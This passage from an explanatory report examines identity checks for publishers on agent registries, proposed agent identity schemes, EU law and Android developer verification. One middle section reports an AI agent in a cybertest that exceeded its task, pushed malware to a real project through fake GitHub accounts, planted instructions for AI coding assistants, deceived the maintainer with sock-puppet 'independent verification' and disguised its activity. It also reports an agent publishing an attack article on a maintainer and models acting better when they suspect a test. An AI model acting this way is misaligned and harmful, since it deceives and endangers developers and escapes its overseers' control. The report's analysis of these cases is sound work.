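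The San Francisco registry is short and selective, but its entry for Amazon's cloud tools specifies the "latest" version of an npm package, so whoever approved the entry in effect approved every future release as well.

The name check can do harm if people mistake it for a safety check. The registry's documentation encourages this mistake by describing verified names as a source of "trust and accountability". Nordic APIs went much further in an October 2025 article, telling readers that the listed servers were "guaranteed to be up-to-date and valid" because the registry contacted them every five seconds. The registry's documentation describes no such check, and its moderation policy gives no such guarantee.

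Users are poorly placed to notice the difference. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which people widely struggled to recognise malicious MCP servers.

A verified name would have done little to stop one real attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes an MCP server on npm that worked with the email service Postmark. Koi found that the server's first fifteen versions did only what they were supposed to do, but version 1.0.16 began copying every email to the developer's server. The developer was already known on GitHub and npm, and could have passed the official registry's checks on the name and the package. Koi's report doesn't show that the server was listed there.

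Marketplaces could prevent some of this confusion by stating next to each server which checks it has passed. A label such as "name verified, code not reviewed" would be accurate and require nothing from the publisher. Applications could also refuse by default to install servers that no marketplace has reviewed, but let users override this. New developers would then have to wait for a review or persuade users to make an exception, so it would make sense to apply the rule first to servers that can read private files or spend money.

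### Names that depend on GitHub

The registry's design principles include neutrality between vendors, but also the use of GitHub for logins to save the maintainers work. In practice, the only free and simple way to get a name is through a GitHub account.

If GitHub suspends Alice's account, she can no longer publish a security fix for io.github.alice/weather-server. She also can't appeal to the registry in the usual way, because that requires opening a GitHub issue. She could buy a domain and list the server again under a new name, but her existing users wouldn't automatically switch to it.

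GitHub's other roles make this dependence more serious. It owns npm, runs a marketplace based on the official registry, and makes Copilot, which competes with other applications that use MCP. A rival would have good reason not to want its developers' names to depend on GitHub's decisions, though this doesn't show that GitHub has treated anyone unfairly.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a US policy group, argues that whoever controls how agents find one another also controls which agents they can see. It wants discovery to run on DNS and promotes a proposal for this. The registry already lets publishers use a domain name instead of a GitHub account, but the domain costs money every year and the setup takes some technical skill. For example, the Mac's built-in encryption program can't create the default type of key, so publishers using a Mac have to install another program.

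Domains and usernames can change hands. If Acme lets its domain expire, the next buyer can add a new key to the DNS record and publish under Acme's old name. Someone who takes over an abandoned GitHub username might be able to do the same, because the authentication guide ties the published name to the username and doesn't mention GitHub's permanent account numbers.

The registry could reduce its dependence on GitHub by accepting logins from other services, such as GitLab, where it already lets publishers store MCPB files. Each new login method would give a very small team more to maintain. Letting publishers add a second proof of identity to an existing name would also help. If Alice lost her GitHub account, she could then keep publishing under io.github.alice with a key from her own domain.

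## Who answers when an AI agent is the publisher

The official MCP Registry can verify that whoever publishes under io.github.alice controls Alice's GitHub account, but not whether the publisher is a person or a program. In July 2026, an AI agent opened several GitHub accounts, used one to submit malicious code to a real software project, and used another to vouch for the code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model, to test how well such models carry out cyberattacks.

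### The July 2026 incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve security challenges on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. It deliberately switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and gave the agents internet access, so they could reach GitHub without escaping containment.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 out of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

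In the most serious run, the agent chose a GitHub project that it wrongly connected with the test. It submitted a code change containing malware, emailed developers under invented identities, and hid instructions meant for AI coding assistants. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a second account to support it. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

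The test conditions probably contributed. In some runs, AISI had mistakenly given the agent instructions that prohibited the intended solution (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). But in other runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October. For AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted the code. They edited the agent's summary of its work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then simulated everything that followed. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the summary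 also contained instructions not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% or less for three later Anthropic models. Those later models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

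For a registry, an agent's own assurance is weak evidence that it has permission to publish something. An honest operator's instructions are also incomplete evidence, because the agent may do things the operator never asked for.

### What the maintainer could have known

The maintainer could see two usernames, what each account had written, and the proposed code, but nothing that showed one program controlled both accounts. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the agent planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback". The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

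A university student raised the alarm. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and began to doubt himself when both accounts disagreed with him. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The people involved could reject the code without knowing who had sent it, but only because someone took the time to check it carefully.

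GitHub had more information than the maintainer, such as the network addresses behind each sign-up. But the agent had hidden its location with a proxy service and the anonymity network Tor. When GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts over malicious repositories, the agent appealed. A registry could therefore be wrong to treat an appeal as a sign of a responsible human publisher.

The accounts didn't match agents one to one either. One agent created several accounts and left instructions that let agents in later runs reuse them. A registry limit of ten uploads a day per account would not have held each agent to ten. If the registry had required two accounts to approve a release, one agent could have supplied both.

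Even with a label reading "Claude Mythos 5", the maintainer would not have known whom to contact. AISI discovered the attack because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, then informed GitHub and the people affected. An operator with poorer monitoring might never have learned that its agent was responsible.

### Program, operator and liable party

When an agent publishes something harmful, investigators need to find out which program acted, who operates it and who is liable. The program includes the model, the software that runs it and the instructions it received. The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and can stop it. The liable party is whoever the law requires to pay compensation or face a penalty. This may be neither the operator nor the model's maker.

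An incident in February 2026 shows why knowing which program published something isn't enough to establish who answers for it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes what happened to its author, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The maintainer closed a code change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer knew that an AI agent had written the article, but not who owned the agent. The operator later came forward voluntarily.

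In AISI's case, the program and operator are known, but responsibility is still debatable. AISI set the task, allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during a run. Anthropic trained the model. Constantin quotes the company as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". The Record reports that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability and what laboratories should disclose.

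A registry can act before settling that argument. It should contact the operator first, because the operator can stop the agent and cancel its credentials within minutes. AISI (2026) accepts a similar responsibility for testing when it argues that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Making the operator pay for everything would be less reasonable, because an operator can't inspect how a company trained its model and may have followed all that company's guidance.

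The problem is more direct when the agent itself releases a package. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 "went to extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to PyPI. A new package on an open registry doesn't need a maintainer's approval, as a contribution to someone else's project would. Human approval of releases, as in npm's staged publishing, might not help if the agent had opened the account itself, because it might also be able to set up the second authentication factor.

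### How the identity schemes work

Several proposals would give agents identities that other programs can check. Some could identify a program reliably without revealing who is responsible for it.

#### Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of a directory modelled on internet domain names and combined with digital certificates, which are signed statements that a given key belongs to a given name. Suppose Acme wants to register its invoice-reading agent. The agent sends its details and a public key to a registration authority. The authority checks the details, including which legal entity is behind the request, and has a certificate authority issue the certificate. The registry stores the certificate with the agent's entry.

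The agent's name could then be a2a://invoiceReader.DocumentProcessing.Acme.v1.0.0, which gives the protocol, agent, main ability, provider and version. When a purchasing agent looks up the name, ANS verifies the signature on the registry's response and checks that Acme's certificate comes from a trusted authority and is still valid. Acme has to renew the registration periodically, and the authority can revoke the certificate if someone steals the key.

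ANS could identify a responsible party because the registration authority checks the legal entity. The strength of that check depends on the authority's policy, which can involve human review or automated checks alone. If the authority only confirmed that someone controlled a domain, the certificate would prove little more than a DNS record does in the MCP Registry.

#### Hardware-anchored identity

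*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each identity to a physical device. Many computers contain a security chip with a unique, manufacturer-certified key that nobody can copy out. To enrol, an agent uses the chip to prove that it is running on that device. The registry records a fingerprint of the chip's public key and rejects any other identity based on the same chip, even through a different registration company. An attacker who wants 1,000 identities therefore needs 1,000 devices.

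Agents without such hardware can still join at a lower level of trust, which makes the scheme more open. But many legitimate publishing agents run on shared cloud systems and would start at that level. An identity and its reputation are permanent, although the registry can cancel the identity's link to a lost or compromised device.

The scheme doesn't require a human operator. Drake compares the registry to a birth certificate office and leaves decisions about behaviour to other services. A maintainer could therefore learn that two contributions came from the same device, but not who owned it. In AISI's incident, this would have helped only if GitHub had required hardware identities and the agent had used one device for both accounts.

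#### AREG and the distributed directories

AREG, another draft, takes a more administrative approach, in which each version has a named responsible party and the registry can retract one version without removing the others. If Acme's agent publishes a harmful version 1.1, people know whom to contact, and version 1.0 can stay available. The name is useful only if someone has checked it, since a fraudster could enter Acme's name.

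AGNTCY and NANDA spread information about agents across many places instead of keeping it all in one central database. AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, divides its directory among many servers, which share an index of where each record is held. Each record has a digest and can carry a signature. NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, uses a small index that points to a longer signed document about each agent. Other organisations can sign claims in that document, so an auditor could confirm that Acme operates the invoice reader.

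A signature in either directory shows who holds a key, and a program can easily create thousands of keys. The directories can carry proof of a company's identity, but someone outside the directories still has to check the company.

| Scheme | What it checks | Does it identify a responsible party? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A certificate | Yes, if the authority checks the legal entity properly | The 2025 draft has expired; the domain seller GoDaddy has announced a registry based on the idea |
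| Hardware-anchored identity | A device's security chip | Not necessarily | The draft expired in October 2026; it lists an early implementation by the author's own service |
| AREG | A responsible party for each version | Yes, if someone checks the name | Draft |
| AGNTCY | A digest and a signature | Only if the signer's identity is known | Working software that organisations can run |
| NANDA | Signed facts about an agent | Only if a trusted organisation has confirmed it | Prototype |

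The two expired documents were individual proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and neither became a standard.

All five schemes are weak against an agent that poses as a person, because it can choose not to enrol. AISI's agent opened ordinary GitHub accounts, and GitHub had no reason to ask for an agent certificate. To close this gap, a platform would have to require proof from human publishers too, or give every unverified account fewer privileges, so rules meant for agents would also affect people.

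### What 1,000 false identities cost

The main argument for device-based identity is that it makes false identities expensive. The table tests this with assumed prices: $0.50 for an email account bought in bulk, $10 for a domain for one year, $30 for a security key, and $150 for a cheap computer with a security chip. The table leaves out the attacker's labour.

| Basis of the identity | Assumed price each | 2 identities | 36 identities | 1,000 identities |
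|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | $0.50 | $1 | $18 | $500 |
| Domain | $10 | $20 | $360 | $10,000 |
| Security key | $30 | $60 | $1,080 | $30,000 |
| Computer with a security chip | $150 | $300 | $5,400 | $150,000 |

At these prices, requiring a security key instead of an email account makes each identity 60 times as expensive. For a campaign like FakeGit, which used about 6,600 accounts, the total would rise from about $3,300 to about $198,000.

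The cost of security keys would hardly deter smaller attacks. AISI's agent needed only two accounts for its conversation with the maintainer, and keys for both would cost $60. ClawHavoc's largest uploader would have needed 36 accounts under a daily limit of ten new skills per account. Keys for those would cost $1,080, which a single stolen cryptocurrency wallet could cover.

An attacker also has to buy a replacement each time a registry bans an identity, whereas an honest publisher pays once. If a registry bans a $30 identity after ten malicious uploads, the attacker spends $3 on hardware per upload, compared with $30 if the ban comes after the first. Fast detection therefore raises the attacker's costs as much as expensive hardware does, and it costs honest publishers less.

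Drake's design may have a loophole because the draft includes virtual security chips, which cloud providers create in software, among the components that can support an identity. If renting a small cloud machine with one of these chips costs $0.05 an hour, an attacker could enrol 1,000 identities for about $50, less than the email accounts would cost, unless the cloud provider noticed or the registry ranked virtual chips lower. Domains have a similar loophole if a registry treats each free subdomain as a separate identity.

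The AISI simulations give some evidence that even modest obstacles help. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the 100 scenarios, the main reason it recorded was usually a practical barrier. In one example, it couldn't get an email account or pass GitHub's test for human users. But in July it did open real accounts, and sign-up tests that work now may not stop later agents. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that models deterred mainly by practical barriers may attack more often when those barriers are lower.

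### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Technical identity can help people find an operator, but the operator's duties depend on the law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold or supplied commercially in the EU. It places the main duties on the manufacturer, defined as a natural or legal person who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A free product can still count as commercial, for example if it promotes a paid service.

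An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it can't be the manufacturer. If Acme sells an invoice-reading program and lets an agent write and release the updates, Acme has the same duties as if its employees had done the work. Acme can't avoid those duties by showing that nobody at the company approved an update.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Most of the Act's other requirements, including secure design and contact details for the manufacturer, apply from 11 December 2027.

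The 24-hour deadline is a problem for a company that lets agents publish without keeping good records. If Acme has 40 publishing agents and can't tell which one released version 1.1, it may struggle to find the other affected products in time. A log that connects each release to an agent, its instructions and an employee in charge would be useful under this law even if Acme never joined a public identity scheme.

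#### Volunteers, foundations and registries

The Act places few duties on non-commercial open-source work. A hobbyist who publishes a free weather server without seeking a profit doesn't have a manufacturer's duties, even if they accept donations. People who contribute code to an open-source project they aren't responsible for are also exempt.

Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, such as some foundations, count as stewards. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, and their limited reporting duties depend on their role in the project. They don't face the Act's fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for manufacturers.

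Under the Act, a registry such as npm or ClawHub doesn't become a distributor of software, or legally responsible for it, just by hosting it in an open repository. This protects open registries, but it also means the law doesn't require them to check who their publishers are.

If the maintainer in AISI's incident had accepted the malicious code, the Act would not have put a manufacturer's duties on the account that submitted it. If the project had been a commercial product in the EU, those duties would have fallen on its owner, the victim of the deception. Customers can identify the owner, and the owner can issue a fix, which is a reason to put the duties there. But doing so does little to deter the operator of an anonymous agent.

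Some agent components may also fall outside the Act. The Act defines software as consisting of computer code, and a skill can consist entirely of written instructions. A regulator could treat such a skill as part of a larger software product, but the wording is open to dispute. A remote MCP server that isn't part of a product on a customer's device may count as an online service, which other EU laws cover.

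#### Changes since the Act was adopted

The main proposed change is a single entry point for incident reports that companies now have to send to different authorities. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission published in November 2025. The entry point would build on the platform planned for the Cyber Resilience Act and reduce duplicate paperwork, but manufacturers would keep their duties and AI agents still wouldn't be legal persons.

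Victims have to seek compensation under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, property damage and the loss of some personal data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, it exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Someone who loses data because of a hobbyist's free skill might still sue under ordinary national law, but would usually have to prove the hobbyist was at fault.

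### Anonymity, control and borrowed identities

A public rule that every publisher must name a responsible person would end anonymous publishing. A developer who writes a tool for avoiding censorship may have good reason to hide from their government. Many others don't want their home address attached to a free plugin. These people would leave, while a determined criminal could get around the rule by buying someone else's identity documents.

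A registry could keep a publisher's name private and release it only under a court order, while other users see a consistent pseudonym. This preserves some privacy, but the registry would hold a database that hackers and governments will want. A less intrusive rule would require only commercial publishers to name a responsible party, since the Cyber Resilience Act will make them provide contact details for products on the EU market anyway. Volunteers could stay pseudonymous but start with low upload limits, which registries could raise as the volunteers build a record. Android's compulsory identity checks for developers are an example of a broader rule.

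Identity schemes also give power to whoever issues or recognises the identities. If an ANS authority wrongly revoked the certificates for Acme's agents, they would disappear from searches, much as they would after a wrongful revocation in AgentHub. In Drake's proposal, a governance body decides which hardware makers to trust. An honest developer with a chip from an unrecognised maker would still have to use the lower level.

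Drake proposes dividing the work between competing registration companies and letting organisations run their own namespaces. Acme, for example, could issue identities in its own namespace without asking a central authority. But an attacker with a $10 domain could do the same and create thousands of agents, so other services would have to judge the whole domain instead of trusting each agent separately.

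Even with an honest authority, identities can be stolen or rented. A security chip stops a thief from copying its key, but malware on the computer may still be able to use the chip to sign something. A person could also enrol a device properly and then rent a spammer access to it. Drake's rule against transferring identities forbids this, but a registry can't easily tell who is giving the commands.

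Rented credentials can at least be traced to someone who agreed to the arrangement. A registry can ban that person's device, and a court may be able to hold them responsible if they live somewhere it can reach. If the credentials were stolen, the person they identify is another victim. Permanent reputation is especially harsh in this case, because a developer whose laptop was infected for one night could have trouble publishing for years. A registry that can retract individual versions, as in AREG, can withdraw what the thief released, replace the stolen credentials, and leave the developer's earlier work available.

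## Android: identity checks for every app developer

Google is making identity checks compulsory for almost everyone who publishes Android apps, including people who never use its store. Until now, a developer could put an app on a website and let anyone install it without dealing with Google. Installing an app from outside an official store is usually called sideloading.

Frey (2025) announced the identity checks on 25 August 2025 in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*. They apply to certified devices, which come with Google's services and its malware scanner, Play Protect. F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, estimates that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (cited in The Hacker News, 2026). Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app. Frey compares this to an airport, where checking a traveller's identity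 is separate from screening their bags.

### What a developer has to prove

A developer who publishes only outside Google Play opens an account in a new console, pays $25 and proves their identity. Beebom lists a legal name, address, email address and phone number among the required details, and individuals also need a government ID. An organisation needs a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that can take up to 28 days to arrive, and must prove that it controls its website.

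The developer then registers each app by submitting its package name, a unique identifier such as com.example.weather, and a copy of the app signed with the developer's private key, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. Google ties the name and the key to the developer's account. Someone who copies the app can't sign it with that key, so the copy doesn't count as registered. But a fraudster could register a lookalike such as com.examples.weather with their own key.

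A developer who has lost the key can't register the app, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Most developers on Google Play had little to do, because Google has checked identities there since 2023 and could register most of their apps automatically.

### Exceptions

Google left several routes open for apps from developers who have not proved their identity.

| Route | Fee and ID | Who can install the app |
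|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | $25 and ID | Anyone, as before |
| Limited distribution | Neither | Owners of up to 50 devices, by invitation |
| Advanced flow | Neither | Anyone who has completed a one-time setup with a 24-hour wait |
| Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool for developers | Neither | Anyone who installs the app with the tool, usually from a computer |
| A company's own store | Neither | Employees with devices that the company manages |

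Limited distribution is for students and hobbyists. Google first capped it at 20 devices and later raised the cap to 50, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The advanced flow lets experienced users install apps from unverified developers. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user turns on the setting for these apps in the phone's developer options, unlocks the device again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone, wait 24 hours and return to the setting, where they can allow the apps for seven days or indefinitely.

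These steps target a fraud in which a caller pressures the victim into installing a fake app that empties their bank account. The restart cuts off the call and any remote access, and the wait gives the victim a day to contact the bank. But a caller whose app is registered avoids these steps, so the wait protects people only as long as criminals find it hard to get verified accounts.

The rule can also make some phones less secure. A user who hasn't completed the advanced flow can't update an unregistered app already on the phone, except through ADB. If the update fixes a security hole, the user keeps the vulnerable version. Someone who chose the seven-day option would presumably have the same problem from the eighth day.

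### The rollout so far

Frey's original timetable applied the rule from September 2026 to every app installed on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google later narrowed this first phase. Since 30 September, the rule has applied in those countries to apps from seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. It does not yet apply to sideloaded apps or to apps from other stores, including F-Droid.

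The worldwide rollout will begin in January 2027 with the same seven distributors. Google plans to extend it over several months to every source of apps on certified devices with Android 7 or newer.

Pogorelec reports that developers have registered millions of apps since verification opened in March, and that Google says these apps make up over 99% of Android installs. That figure includes Google Play, where most developers had already proved their identity. For installs from outside Google Play, Google (2026) claimed only "a large majority" in June. The percentage also hides small projects, because an app with 300 users hardly affects it.

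No figures on fraud or malware from the four countries appear to be public. Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that "apparently, nothing exploded", and people outside Google can say little more than that. Even detailed figures would reveal little about sideloading, since the rule does not yet apply to it.

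The next stage could provide a better test. If checks on sideloaded apps start in some countries a few months before others, Google could compare fraud in the two groups during the gap. Outsiders could judge the result only if Google published the start dates and fraud counts.

### Whether 50 times more malware justifies the rule

Google's main evidence is that it found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than in apps available through Google Play. In March, Forsythe (2026) raised the figure to over 90 times in *Android developer verification*. Frey doesn't give the underlying counts or say whether the comparison adjusts for the number of installs. The increase could therefore mean more malware outside the store, less malware inside it, or a change in what Google measured.

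Even if the first figure is right and compares rates, it doesn't show that identity checks would help, because Google Play also reviews and scans apps. If 50 of every 100,000 sideloaded installs were malicious, compared with one on Google Play, identity checks might cut the number from 50 to 25, with reviews and scans removing another 24. Or identity checks might cut it to two, with reviews and scans removing only one more. Both cases produce the same 50-fold difference, but extending identity checks alone to sideloading would help much more in the second.

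A comparison of Google Play before and after it introduced identity checks would be more informative. Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* (2025) dates the store's D-U-N-S requirement to 31 August 2023 and repeats Google's claim that the requirement reduced abuse. Frey says Google has "seen firsthand" how much identification helps, but gives no numbers. Bitdefender notes that criminals often find new ways past the store's protections.

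Google's explanation of how the rule would work is more convincing than its statistic. When Google removes a malicious app today, an anonymous criminal can release another one almost immediately. Under the new rule, Google can ban the developer behind the app, who then needs another identity and another $25. An attacker using as many accounts as FakeGit, about 6,600, would pay roughly $165,000 in fees and need thousands of identity documents.

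The rule could help even if it didn't deter the most determined criminals. If registered apps really account for over 99% of installs, Google can make the rest harder to install without disturbing most users. Much of the malware may be in that remaining 1%, though Google hasn't published how much. The benefit would shrink as criminals learned to register with stolen or borrowed documents.

Frey also cites support from Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand. Their support shows that organisations dealing with fraud want the rule, but they backed it in early discussions, a year before anyone could have seen results.

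### Developers who want to stay anonymous

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, argues that malware authors can register while dissidents and independent developers often can't. The developer of a censorship-avoidance tool could register and trust Google with their legal name. According to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*, the company's legal process for handling government requests will not change. That is some protection, but a developer whose government has arrested people for similar work may not want a record of their name to exist.

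Google recommends limited distribution or the advanced flow for developers who prefer to remain unverified. Limited distribution reaches at most 50 devices, too few for a tool that thousands of people need. The advanced flow keeps the developer anonymous and allows any number of users, but each user has to find the developer options and wait a day, which may be too long for someone whose government has just blocked a messaging service.

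The anonymity objection is still weaker than it was in August 2025, because Google announced the advanced flow that November after criticism from experienced users. The rule now makes anonymous publishing inconvenient instead of impossible, and much of the inconvenience falls on users.

Developers in sanctioned countries can't verify their identity because Google can't legally do business with them. The checks don't run on phones located in comprehensively sanctioned countries, so developers there can still distribute apps to local users. But someone abroad would need the advanced flow or ADB to install the same apps.

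### Volunteer projects

F-Droid builds many of its apps from public source code and signs them with its own keys. This complicates registration, because Google wants developers to prove they control the signing key, and the volunteer who wrote the app doesn't hold it. In the F-Droid forum thread *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading*, one participant pointed out that F-Droid had no process for signing Google's verification file. Another expected F-Droid to create a process, sign the file and pass it to the developer to submit.

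Google has since made this easier. With a developer's authorisation, app stores can register apps through Google's new programming interfaces, and Google has published a guide for apps on open-source registries. Pogorelec reports Google's estimate that registering an app takes less than ten minutes. That is a small burden for an active developer with the right documents and keys. But an app whose author stopped maintaining it in 2021 may have nobody to register it, even if people still use it and the code is harmless.

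An agent registry would face the same problem with skills that volunteers wrote once and left on GitHub. It could reduce the damage by applying identity checks to new releases first, while still serving existing versions that someone has reviewed.

### One company's control

heise online's *F-Droid* reports the store's view that the rule would make Google the gatekeeper for all Android apps. F-Droid has asked regulators in Europe and the United States to investigate. Android Authority quotes its principle that a computer's owner "should have the right to run whatever programs you want". In a later reply, it also objected to the word "sideloading", because the word makes an ordinary installation sound like a loophole.

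Developers can still use any store or website, as Google points out, but they now need Google's approval of their identity for an ordinary installation, even from a competitor's store. If Google wrongly suspended a developer's account, the developer could lose ordinary installations everywhere at once.

Keep Android Open is also worried about the exceptions. Google delivers the advanced flow through Play Services, its own software on the phone, so it could tighten or remove the option without updating Android. The campaign overstates its case by claiming there is "no opt-out", because it then describes a nine-step opt-out.

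LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, is not affected by the rule and takes a more moderate view. *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes its argument that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers is "a convenient side effect" of Google's solution. That seems right. Google's motives matter less than whether developers can challenge its decisions, and letting them appeal to someone outside the company would address this objection better than raising the device limit.

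Public opinion is hard to gauge. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports an Android Authority poll in which 82% of respondents called the advanced flow overkill or said it makes Android less open. The respondents were readers of an Android news site who chose to vote, so they probably sideload more apps than most people.

### What agent registries can and can't copy

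Android apps normally pass through the phone's installer, which can refuse them. An agent can load a skill without an installer, because a skill can be a page of text. If a client refused skills from unverified publishers, an attacker could put the same instructions on a website for the agent to read, much as AIR did with its test skill. The client could still ask the user before the agent runs a downloaded program. MCP servers are more like apps, because a client has to connect to one before using its tools and could check the publisher then.

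No company controls agent software the way Google controls certified phones. If one registry demanded government ID, publishers could move to another, and agents could follow them. This makes a universal rule harder to enforce, but it also makes one registry's mistake less likely to shut a developer out everywhere.

An automated publisher has no identity document of its own, so Android checks the account holder instead. A build system can register apps automatically, but only under an account held by a person or organisation. If Acme's agent registered 30 apps this way, Google would know that Acme was behind them. Agent registries could also check account holders, whichever technical identity scheme they chose. The check would not identify an agent that used stolen documents, but an agent acting without its operator's knowledge would first have to obtain them.

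Registries could also copy the link between names and keys without requiring identity documents. A pseudonymous developer can prove that today's release comes from the same key as last year's, and honest developers give up almost nothing by doing so.

The exception for small publishers is also worth copying, because it limits how much harm an unidentified publisher can do. A registry could let pseudonymous publishers serve a small number of users and require identification only when they want to reach more. But an attacker with 1,000 such accounts, each limited to 50 devices, could reach 50,000 devices. On Android, each person has to accept an invitation, which slows this kind of attack. An agent might accept invitations automatically, so the registry would need approval from the agent's user. It would also have to count users instead of downloads, because downloads include repeated installations.

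The 24-hour wait would be less useful for agents than for people. A frightened person may calm down or call someone during the wait, but an agent that has accepted a malicious instruction may still carry it out a day later. As with a minimum-age rule, the delay helps only if someone examines the component in the meantime. The fingerprint or PIN requirement is the better part to copy, provided the agent can't supply it. Android also exempts ADB installs from the wait, so a coding agent with ADB access to its user's phone could install an unregistered app without delay.
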